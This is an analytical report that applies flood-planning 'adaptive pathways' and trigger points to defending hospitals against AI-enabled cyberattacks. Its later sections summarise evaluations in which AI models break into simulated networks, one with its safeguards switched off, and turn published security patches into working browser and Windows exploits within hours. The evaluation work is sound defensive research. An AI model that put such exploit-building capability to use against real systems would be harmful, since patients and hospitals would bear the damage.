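# Adaptive pathways and trigger points for moving from generic to tailored defences against AI threats

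## What adaptive pathways are, and how generic and tailored defences differ

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways is a method for planning against a threat whose timing and size nobody can predict. Planners choose a first measure, list the measures that could replace it later, and decide in advance which observation will trigger each one. Water planners developed the method for rising seas and changing rivers, and the flood plans for the Thames Estuary and the Dutch delta use it. The timing and size of attacks that use artificial intelligence (AI) are similarly hard to predict.

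Suppose an invented country has to protect 200 hospitals from AI-enabled attacks on their computer networks. (All numbers for this country, here and later, are illustrative.) Its health ministry can buy a *generic defence*, a measure that helps against many threats, so the ministry doesn't need to know which will come. For example, copies of patient records on disks with no network connection are useful after ransomware, a fire or a botched software update. Or the ministry can buy a *tailored defence*, which counters one identified threat and is of little use against others, such as a filter that recognises the traffic of one particular AI hacking tool. Buying the filter today wastes the money if attackers never use that tool, but if the ministry waits until the tool has shut down wards, the filter will be too late to prevent that damage.

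Preparing too little and preparing too much can both do harm, and it is not obvious which is worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked, describes both risks. Too little preparation can leave dangerous capabilities in use without safeguards, and that failure is easy to see. Too much preparation takes money from present problems, and rules that come too early can also cripple defensive uses of AI. Planners tend to underrate these harms because they are diffuse and hard to count. The report recommends looking for actions that have value in every scenario. For the hospitals, that means starting with backups, but they still have to decide when to go further.

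The ministry can't settle this by working out the odds because it faces *deep uncertainty*, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a paper on climate policy, quotes a standard definition, in which the model of the system and its inputs are "not known or widely agreed on by the stakeholders to the decision". The arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain in this way, unlike a roulette wheel, where nobody knows the next number but everyone agrees on the odds. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. They also report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task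 moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart. A plan that depends on such a date will need frequent revision.

### From forecasts to failure conditions

Dutch water planners had this difficulty with the climate. When new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, they had to update every strategic plan based on the old ones. Most climate studies start with a scenario and work out its effects. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change and sea level*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started instead with flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and asked how much change the existing management of each could take before it missed its objectives.

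That limit is a *tipping point* ("adaptation tipping point" in the flood literature), the condition under which a measure stops meeting its objective. A measure can reach its tipping point without collapsing. A dike, for example, can stand for decades after it stops providing the protection the law requires.

So the planner asks under what conditions a measure fails, instead of what will happen when. Suppose a town's dike gives enough protection until the sea has risen by one metre. That limit depends only on the dike and the town's safety standard, so engineers can check it, and it doesn't change when climate forecasts are revised. Forecasts still help estimate when the sea will have risen that far, but a rough range is enough. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave the method its name, uses estimates such as "within 50 years on average,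 40 at the earliest, 60 at the latest".

The same dike can illustrate the other terms. A *pathway* is a sequence of measures, each taking over when the one before it no longer suffices, such as the dike now and a storm barrier later. A *signpost* is a quantity that shows a tipping point approaching, in this case the average sea level at the harbour gauge. The *trigger value* is the value of the signpost at which an agreed action starts. It has to lie below the tipping point because a barrier takes time to build. *Lead time* runs from the signpost reaching its trigger value to the new measure working, and it includes detection and decision as well as construction. If the lead time is 20 years and the sea rises by at most a centimetre a year, the sea can rise 20 centimetres before the barrier works, so the trigger value is 80 centimetres, 20 below the tipping point of 100. A *preparatory action*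 is a cheap early step that shortens the lead time of a later measure or keeps that measure possible. For example, the town can buy the land for the barrier now so that nobody builds houses on it.

Signposts and triggers came from a separate line of work on policymaking. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997) called for triggers for contingency plans, and for limits beyond which officials should reassess the whole policy. In 2001 Warren Walker and others set out adaptive policymaking, in which planners adopt a basic plan, watch for signs that it is going wrong and prepare their responses beforehand. Haasnoot and colleagues merged this with adaptation pathways, an approach developed around tipping points, because each could fill a gap in the other. Adaptive policymaking gave planners little help with ordering measures or choosing between hedging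 now and waiting for a trigger. A map of pathways showed the order of measures but did not show how to turn the map into a plan.

The early evidence for the merged method was modest. Haasnoot and colleagues tested it on part of the Rhine delta, with many simplifying assumptions, and called this a first tentative test. They also accepted an older point about planning research, that nobody can prove a long-term planning method in the short term, and that one plan's success is weak evidence for the method unless a rival plan ran alongside it.

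The method now has seven steps (the 2013 paper listed eight, followed by implementation and monitoring). Planners (1) describe the system, its objectives and the uncertainties; (2) find the conditions under which the current system fails; (3) list further measures and find the tipping point of each; (4) assemble the measures into pathways and compare them; (5) choose the first measures, preparatory actions, signposts and trigger values; (6) put the first measures in place; and (7) monitor the signposts and act on them.

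### A matter of degree

Offline backups are a generic defence against network attacks, and a patch for one known software flaw is a tailored one. For disease, a stockpile of masks is generic and a vaccine against one strain of one virus is tailored. The tailored measure is usually stronger where it applies. The patch keeps out an intruder who relies on that flaw, whereas backups only help the victim recover afterwards. But somebody has to find the flaw before anyone can write the patch, while a buyer of masks needs to know only that an airborne disease may come.

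Many measures fall between generic and tailored. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner lists several that governments could take against AI-assisted biological attack, which she presents as a non-specialist's sketch. A universal flu vaccine would work without anyone having to predict the strain, but it would not protect against a coronavirus. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could catch people trying to make many different pathogens, but it would not help in a natural outbreak. Even the most clearly generic measures have such limits. Masks do not stop cholera, and backups do not help patients whose stolen records have been published. A defence is therefore generic only relative to a list of threats, and planners who call a defence generic should be able to provide that list.

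Generic defences also partly overlap with what RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls "no regret" investments, which benefit a society whether or not a new risk appears. A stockpile of masks is a generic defence, but a society may well regret the expense if the masks expire unused.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time available to make the switch the *adaptation buffer*. It is the period between knowing what AI will soon enable attackers to do and that ability becoming widely available. The first AI model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls fast, and Toner notes that the same ability often runs on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into hospital software. The hospitals' buffer lasts until attackers can get an equally capable model, perhaps an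 *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, as they can with Meta's Llama 3.

If a tailored defence's lead time, the time needed to put it in place, is longer than the buffer, the time the ministry has, the defence will come late even if the ministry acts on the first day, unless preparatory actions have already shortened the work.

AI developers have a related device, the *if-then commitment*, which is a promise that if an AI model has a specified capability, specified protections will be in place. For instance, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will already have secured the model against theft. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presents these commitments as a way to prepare for risks without needlessly slowing the technology.

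### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Backups and masks don't change the AI models themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for such measures. It traces harm along a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Companies and regulators can intervene in development and spread, for example by training models to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who has access. Adaptation, as the paper defines it, takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the expected damage from them.

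It can do so at each of the remaining points in the chain. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails aimed at particular people) to get into a company's systems. The company can help to avoid the attack by making staff names and contact details hard to find. It can defend against the attack by teaching staff to spot such messages and by letting very few of them see sensitive files, so that the break-in fails even if the emails arrive. If the break-in succeeds, false documents planted on the servers beforehand are a remedy, because they make the stolen material less valuable. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements against cyberterrorism (avoidance), AI tools that find and patch flaws (defence), and backup power for hospitals (remedy).

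Their case for adaptation rests largely on falling costs. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 needed. As the number of developers grows, it becomes harder to control what each one builds and releases. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses cars as a precedent. Seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving helped road deaths start to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. This is encouraging for adaptation in general, though adapting to cars took decades.

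Bernardi and colleagues do not sort measures into generic and tailored, and each of their categories includes both kinds. Remedies tend to be generic because many different threats cause the same few harms. A hospital's backup generator, for example, works whether a hacker, a storm or a construction accident cut the power. Defences closer to the attack more often depend on knowing what the attack is. Both tendencies have exceptions. Planted documents are a remedy for one kind of theft, and a law against computer intrusion helps to deter attacks with almost any tool.

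The framework also begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular AI system could lead to harm. Society then chooses responses, implements them, measures their effect and starts again. This cycle has no tipping points or trigger values, so the health ministry could use it to draw up a good list of measures but would still have to decide when to move from one to the next.

### How far anyone has applied the method to AI

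As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that takes an AI threat through all seven steps, though several works share parts of the approach. *Rebooting AI Governance*, an online essay, proposes using computer simulations of governments, companies and users to search for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of scenarios, but it calls its two examples very rough and preliminary. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate policy. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) combines monitoring of AI capabilities with controls that depend on conditions. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) is about using AI to help environmental planners, rather than about AI as a threat.

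Mengesha (2026) comes closest in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which argues that the leading AI companies' safety policies have clear internal triggers but lack "external signposts, and pre-committed adaptation pathways". Mengesha proposes a registry, kept by a public authority, where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance. Each plan would list the thresholds for action, the actions and the resources to support them. A hospital operator, for example, could file a trigger value. Others could then see its plan and find gaps in it, but the operator would still have to work out when its present defences fail and what should follow them.

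Sarma and colleagues also want triggers, though looser ones. They write that if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, planners should revisit any assumption that advanced AI is far off. But they warn against "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and surpassed benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once AI systems reach them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

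This is a serious objection, and it is strongest against milestones for AI in general, where nobody has settled what should happen when one is reached. A trigger value on a pathway is narrower because it belongs to one defence with a stated limit and starts a measure the planner has already chosen. The health ministry will find that limit harder to state than an engineer who can work out how much sea-level rise a dike will take, because the limit of a hospital's backups depends on what the attackers try next.

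## How the Thames and Dutch flood plans use triggers

London and the Netherlands have both run adaptive flood plans for more than ten years. In that time, planners have changed their dates mostly because of new projections, better models and more realistic estimates of how long the work takes, and rarely because a gauge reached a preset value.

### The Thames plan

London can flood when a storm pushes extra seawater up the Thames on top of a high tide. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London, can shut out such a tide. Upstream of the barrier, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes when a tide would come over them. Downstream, walls and smaller barriers have to withstand the storm tides. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the ten-year monitoring review of the plan, counts 1.42 million people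 and £321 billion worth of homes behind these defences.

The Environment Agency manages flood risk in England, and the government approved its plan for the Thames estuary in 2012. The planners assumed that the sea would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100, but they wanted a plan that could adapt to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a summary of the earlier five-year review, gives both figures.

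The original plan set four deadlines for construction. The walls downstream of the barrier had to be higher by 2040 and those upstream by 2065. By 2070 London would need an upgraded or new barrier and a second round of work downstream. The second round upstream was due by 2100. The height of each step is fixed, but its date can move. If projections of sea-level rise go up, the agency brings the dates forward, and if they go down, it can wait. If they go up a great deal, it can switch to a different pathway.

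The planners first favoured either upgrading the present Thames Barrier or building another at Long Reach, further downstream. When the Environment Agency redid the economics for its 2023 update, the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer. According to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency is therefore keeping every option open until the decision, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach, and will reassess them all by 2030. Another option is a barrier with two sets of gates. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that the agency cannot justify the extra cost at current projections but expects to need such a barrier eventually.

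Keeping options open takes preparation. The plan's budget includes money to secure land for future defences. By 2030, each stretch of riverside should also have a strategy that councils can build into their local plans, so that new development leaves room for higher walls. Until 2035, the plan consists mostly of such preparation and of maintaining what already exists, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

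### From fifty closures to a date

The planners based the deadline for the upstream walls on how often the barrier can close before it reaches its tipping point. The Environment Agency says the barrier may become less reliable if it closes too often, because engineers can't maintain it properly. Frequent closures also obstruct ships and affect water quality upstream. The agency therefore set the tipping point at an average of 50 closures a year.

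The gates must close when a tide threatens to come over the upstream walls, so closures become more frequent as the sea rises. Higher walls allow the agency to leave the gates open for higher tides. To find the deadline for raising the walls, the planners project future tide heights, estimate the number of closures each year, and find when the average will reach 50 a year. They then subtract the time needed for planning and construction to get the date by which work must begin.

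The agency cannot forecast tides exactly, so it sometimes closes the gates as a precaution. The plan's projections assume that by 2040 the forecasts will be accurate to within 20 centimetres for every high tide. By 2021 they were that accurate for almost all high tides. If the forecasts don't reach the assumed accuracy by 2040, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls earlier, even if the sea rises exactly as expected.

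The limit on closures is one part of a wider monitoring system with ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- the operation of the barriers
- people, property, infrastructure and policy
- erosion and deposition of sand and mud
- habitat
- the social, cultural and commercial value of the river
- public and institutional attitudes to flood risk

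The first seven indicators feed into the programme for upgrading the defences. Planners use the others for different purposes, such as working out how much replacement marsh to create. The agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten. It finished the first check in 2016 and the second in 2021, and revised the plan in 2023. The plan's home page, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), records that a summary of the third check, the 15-year monitoring review, was published in August 2026.

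### A record winter that changed nothing

The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, against a previous record of 24. If the agency had treated 50 closures in any one year as its trigger, it would have had to start raising walls across west and central London decades ahead of schedule.

It didn't, for two good reasons. First, the limit applies to an average over years, and the number of closures varies widely with the weather and long tidal cycles. Second, most of that winter's closures were for river flooding. After very heavy rain, the agency shut the gates at high tide to leave room for river water coming down from the west. Carbon Brief counted 43 closures by 18 February 2014, 38 for river flooding and five for tides. The plan proposes to phase out this use of the barrier by 2035, partly to keep closures below the limit for longer.

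In its five-year review, completed in 2016, the Environment Agency found no trend in closures, the highest river flows or peak surge levels. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected, but the average rise over 70 years was slower than projected. The agency concluded that the estuary was changing broadly as expected and did not change the dates.

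That conclusion rested on incomplete data. The agency had no wave measurements and could not measure the mudflats and saltmarsh accurately. It had a method for monitoring the land-use planning indicator but no results yet, and it relied on a national survey of public attitudes that might not represent people on the estuary. Most of these gaps mattered little for the height of the walls. The missing wave data could have mattered, but the design of the walls includes an allowance for waves.

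### What moved the dates in 2023

Seven years later the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050, although the 2021 monitoring review had found no statistically significant increase in the number of barrier closures.

However, the inputs to the calculation had changed. New national climate projections came out in 2018, and the Environment Agency planned for the highest of them, a sea level rise of 1.15 metres at Southend between 1990 and 2100. It also corrected its baseline, the estimate of how high the largest regular tides already are. A higher baseline brings the deadline forward even if the projected rate of rise stays the same, because the tides have less far to rise before they reach the walls.

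A better model then changed the estimate of closures. The older method used a single projected water level, the average height of spring tides, which are the highest tides in each fortnight. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a replacement that they and colleagues developed in 2021 and 2022. It simulates many possible futures, each with its own storms and tidal cycles, and counts the closures in each. Users can vary the river flows and the accuracy of forecasts. Tides run higher in some years than in others, and closures cluster when a high phase of the tidal cycle coincides with a higher sea level. Brand and Haigh say the 15-year shift reflected these peaks as well as the new climate data.

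Downstream, the higher projection implied an earlier deadline, but the new, lower baseline for storm tides implied a later one. The agency noted in 2021 that these changes alone might even have allowed a later deadline, but it kept 2040. It also raised its estimate of how long the planning takes from 5 years to between 10 and 15. To meet the same deadline, planners would therefore have to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, and earlier still if construction takes several years.

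The Environment Agency moved the date for choosing the barrier's successor from 2050 to 2040 for a similar reason. The successor still had to be working by 2070, but the agency wanted enough time for planning and approval before construction began. In effect, it had raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30.

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 update | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
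| Raise downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 | Date unchanged, but planning must start earlier |
| Raise upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 | Higher projection, corrected baseline, new closure model |
| Choose the barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 | More time for planning and approval |
| Have the successor working | 2070 | 2070 | Unchanged |

The history of the present barrier suggests that 30 years is realistic. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, recounts that pressure to build it began after the flood of 1953. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work started in 1974, and the barrier came into use in 1982. Construction took eight of those 29 years, and deciding what to build and where took most of the rest, even though the flood had made the need obvious.

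### Ageing defences

One indicator did fall below its threshold. The Environment Agency wants at least 98 per cent of the estuary's walls and embankments to be in their required condition, but in 2021 the figure was 97.5 per cent, down from 98.6 at the five-year review. The agency saw the decline as a possible sign that the defences were deteriorating faster than it had expected when it drew up the maintenance programme, although a wall below its required condition may still be safe.

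The agency responded with repairs, giving priority to the weak walls in its own care and promising to work with the owners of the others. It did not move any construction deadline in response to the 98 per cent target. That seems reasonable, since a crumbling wall needs repair regardless of sea level. But in the plan's clearest case of a measured value crossing a threshold, the agency continued with the same measure rather than moving to the next one on the pathway.

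Repairs are also harder to order than the target implies. The agency maintains only 12 per cent of the defences (39 per cent by length). In London, an 1879 act lets it enforce maintenance and recover the cost from owners, but it has no express power to do so outside London. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) reported on a meeting where engineers and agency staff discussed whether the coming upgrades would need new legislation.

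The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than the 2012 estimate, and lists faster deterioration and inflation among the causes. Defences elsewhere in England are probably deteriorating too. Across the country, the share of flood defences in the required condition in places where a failure would do most harm fell from 97.7 per cent in 2017/18 to 92.6 per cent in 2023/24, according to the government's *Percentage of flood or coastal risk management assets, in high consequence systems*.

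The barrier may also be wearing out. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers it might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, rather than in 2070. According to The Greenwich Wire's summary, the officials said this was because the gates were closing more often than expected. On the record, the agency said only that it was assessing options, including an upgrade or a replacement.

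If the officials are right, the 2023 timetable no longer works. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build, so one needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision by 2020. A decision in 2040 would be 10 to 20 years late. The original designers expected the existing barrier to last until 2030, and the agency later extended that to 2070, so the estimate of its life has been raised and now lowered.

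The published closure counts only weakly support the officials' explanation. In early 2021 the barrier was nearing its 200th closure. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, gives a total of more than 221 in 2026. If that figure is up to date, the gates have closed roughly four or five times a year since 2021, about the same as the earlier average. The wear may still be real, because a total doesn't show how hard each closure was on the machinery or what engineers found when they inspected it. But an outsider who watched only the number of closures would not have predicted it.

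Rosanes also relays the newspaper's report that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average rather than one bad year, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the higher upstream walls are due. Some officials doubt that the walls can be ready even by 2050, because the agency would have to deal with so many landowners. A delay would shorten the barrier's life, since the walls are meant partly to reduce use of the gates. Delay to one measure on a pathway can therefore bring forward the tipping point of another.

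### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Dutch plan, the Delta Programme, covers the whole country, about a quarter of which lies below sea level. It deals with flood protection, freshwater supply and building in places that may flood. A law in force since 2012 gives it a commissioner, who proposes measures to the government every year, and a fund to pay for them.

Dutch planners call their approach adaptive delta management. They try to connect each short-term decision with the country's long-term needs, keep several strategies open, and prefer measures that they can enlarge later. For example, ships regularly add sand to the Dutch coast to make up for erosion, and they can add more if the sea rises faster. A storm barrier is much harder to adapt because its foundations and gates suit a limited range of sea levels.

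The government took the programme's main decisions in 2014 and reconsiders them every six years. It completed the first revision in 2020, and the second was due in 2026. Between revisions, a Signal Group of experts from bodies such as the national weather institute KNMI and the water research institute Deltares reviews measurements and new research and advises whether the plan needs to change. The Dutch therefore check for warning signs more often than they revise the plan, and they rely on experts to judge those signs.

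This arrangement had its hardest test so far after 2016, when a study suggested that melting of the Antarctic ice sheet could add more than a metre to global sea level by the end of the century. The Delta Programme's scenarios had allowed for about one metre from all causes. In 2018 Deltares published an exploratory study of what a much faster rise would mean for the programme, and in 2019 the government and the commissioner set up a research programme on sea-level rise. The 2020 revision kept the existing strategies as a basis up to 2050 and left open the possibility that the country would need further measures after that.

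The tide gauges had not prompted this research. In its 2018 monitoring report Deltares found no significant acceleration along the Dutch coast. The next edition, for 2022, found one, with the sea rising by about 2.9 millimetres a year since the early 1990s compared with 1.8 before. If the Dutch had waited for the gauges, they would have started their research several years later. Rebuilding their barriers because of one alarming ice model, however, might have meant spending a great deal on a projection that later work could revise. Commissioning research while the evidence was weak was cheap, and it shortened the time they would need to respond if the evidence became strong.

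### Why measurements came second

Forecasts still had a lot of influence on plans that were supposed to depend on them less. The fixed heights worked as intended, because the agency changed its projection, baseline and closure model without having to redesign the steps. But a planner with a 30-year lead time also needs dates, and those still depended on forecasts.

Sea level is a nearly ideal quantity for planners to monitor because it changes slowly, everyone agrees on how to measure it, and the record at Southend goes back to 1911. Between 1911 and 2018, the sea there rose by about 15 centimetres relative to the land. The average rise between 1990 and 2018 was 3.6 millimetres a year. That is less than 2 centimetres between five-year reviews, so the sea will not be half a metre past its trigger value before anyone notices.

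Even so, the measured rate of sea-level rise depends on the years chosen. It was 1.4 millimetres a year over the whole record, but 4.5 over the 15 years that the first review examined. Most of the rise that the planners fear has also not happened yet. For the sea to rise by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, it would have to rise by almost 13 millimetres a year on average after 2018, about three and a half times the recent rate. That would add 38 centimetres in the 30 years that a new barrier might take, compared with 11 at the recent rate. A trigger value in centimetres would therefore still depend on a forecast, because planners must assume a rate of rise to know how much margin to leave.

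The choice of forecast depends partly on how cautious planners want to be. The agency took the highest of the 2018 projections because a flood in London would do extreme damage. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reported in July on a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a sea-level rise of only 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. The study's worst case, with unstable ice sheets, exceeds 15 metres by 2300. The agency's and the study's figures may not share a starting year, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if the lower range proves right, London will have raised some walls earlier than it needed to, which would waste far less money than a flood would cost.

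The Thames experience is mainly evidence about revising a plan, because the plan is still in its first phase and its first big construction deadline is 2040. Nobody knows yet whether the agency can raise the walls or replace the barrier on time. The reviews do show that planners can notice and correct their own errors while there is still time, including errors about how long they take to decide.

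Reviewing the Thames plan every five years is frequent enough because the water rises by only a couple of centimetres between reviews. Toner's adaptation buffer may last only a couple of years, so an attacker's new AI ability could appear and become widely available between two Thames reviews.

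## Finding the point at which generic defences stop being enough

The Thames planners had a numerical limit for their barrier, an average of 50 closures a year. The health ministry with 200 hospitals to protect has no such number yet. A goal like "Keep the hospitals safe from hackers" won't produce one, because it doesn't define how many successful attacks would count as failure. The ministry therefore starts with a measurable objective, that no more than 5 per cent of hospitals lose their clinical systems for over a day in any year. Clinical systems are the ones that staff need to treat patients, such as records, scans and test results. With 200 hospitals, the ministry misses its objective if 11 or more have an outage that long in a year.

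This objective covers interruptions to care, not break-ins or the theft of records. A hospital that restores its records from backups by the evening has met it, even though the intruder got in. A ministry that wanted to protect privacy would need a second objective, and the same defences would stop being enough at a different point.

The next task is to find the least severe condition under which the present defences miss the objective. If x is the level of the threat, m is the measure in use, and P(m, x) is how well that measure performs at that level, the tipping point is

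x* = the smallest x at which P(m, x) < target

For the town's dike, x is the rise in sea level and x* is one metre. In the hospital example, performance is the share of hospitals that get through the year without a long outage, and the target is 95 per cent.

AI threats have no obvious quantity to use as x. Planners could use the difficulty, cost or speed of the attacks that AI can carry out, or the number of people able to launch them. They have to choose one and record their assumptions about the others, because otherwise two people can agree on x*, the point at which generic defences stop being enough, and mean different things. If x* is lower than today's threat, the present defences have already failed and planners should start on the next defensive measure at once.

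### Tests, models and experts

The most direct way to find x* is to stress-test a copy of the system, making the attacks harder until the defences fail. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, does this with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that AI models try to break into. One range, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete it.

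The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Zero Energy's defences therefore stop being enough at a level of ability somewhere between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

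A simulated network differs from a real one, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but with its safeguards off, no security team watching, and a head start from a setup error. The missing security team probably matters most to a hospital planner. Staff who notice an intruder can cut the connection, so x* should be higher than the test suggests for a well-watched network, but it may not be for a hospital with nobody watching at night.

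A stress test also can't show how many people will attack, or how much damage they will do. For that, planners need a risk model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

One way to estimate the harm that AI adds is to calculate the harm with and without AI, take the difference, and adjust it for how the developer releases the model. The release method matters because open weights can expose more people to harm than a service the developer controls.

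The calculation is simple, but its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other parameter values as illustrative. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

Where data are missing, planners can ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different cyberattacks to estimate how much AI would increase the harm from each. For one model, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about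 probabilities of success. They also disagreed more when imagining AI that could do harder tasks.

Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of experts. The language models' estimates of the total risk were lower and less uncertain, but not necessarily right. Seven of the nine attack models indicated that existing AI had already increased the risk, but the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

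The ministry needs all of these methods. Tests can show which intrusions an AI model can complete, experts can estimate how many more attempts would follow, and a risk model can turn that estimate into a number of hospitals. The estimate of attempts is the least reliable part, because the experts disagreed most about this kind of quantity.

### When patching stops working

Researchers have measured how quickly AI can get past one common defence, the routine of installing every software patch soon after it appears. Each patch is a tailored defence against a single flaw, but the routine is generic because users don't need to know which flaw attackers will choose. A published patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, and attackers can use that information against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Security researchers call the time between a patch's release and its installation the *patch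 gap*. The routine reaches its tipping point when attackers can turn a patch into an *exploit*, a working attack on the flaw, in less time than the gap.

Attackers used to need weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix was published. WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites that case and a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The paper then measures how long Anthropic's AI models would take.

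The first experiment used 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Each model worked without internet access and received the published code change and the software from before and after the fix. An exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the new one. Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, two other models produced one each, and the rest produced none. For the patches in the study, the median time between publishing a fix and releasing it to users was 19 days.

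The second experiment used 21 patches for the core of Microsoft Windows, which was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos Preview produced 8 complete attacks, each of which gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model completed one. Even with a fairly fast update service, a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and the forced restart comes only on day 11.

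The experiment also cast doubt on how organisations decide which patches are urgent. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete attack on one rated unlikely. A hospital that postponed patches because of these ratings would be relying on a judgement about human attackers.

Both experiments leave out part of a real attack, since criminals still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test also used the JavaScript component without the protections of the full browser. Few criminals could have had Mythos Preview in June 2026, when Anthropic published the study.

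A later study dealt with the last two limits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests by the research organisation Epoch AI of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The tests targeted the full Firefox browser and used only information available when each version came out. GLM 5.3 compromised all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have stolen files and passwords from someone who merely visited a web page. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours per release, and the fastest attempt took 12.

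The $1,000 price applies only after setup. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research and about the same on Google's Chrome browser, without success on Chrome. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has since fixed. Similar attacks should now be harder, though a stronger model might find another way.

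Still, Firefox is close to a best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, and Mozilla has moved from monthly to weekly minor releases. An attack that takes 12 to 48 hours can be finished well within a week. If the objective is for fixes to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws, weekly patching failed for the releases that Ament and colleagues tested. Hospitals are in a worse position, because medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or software that only the manufacturer can update.

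### Capability or harm

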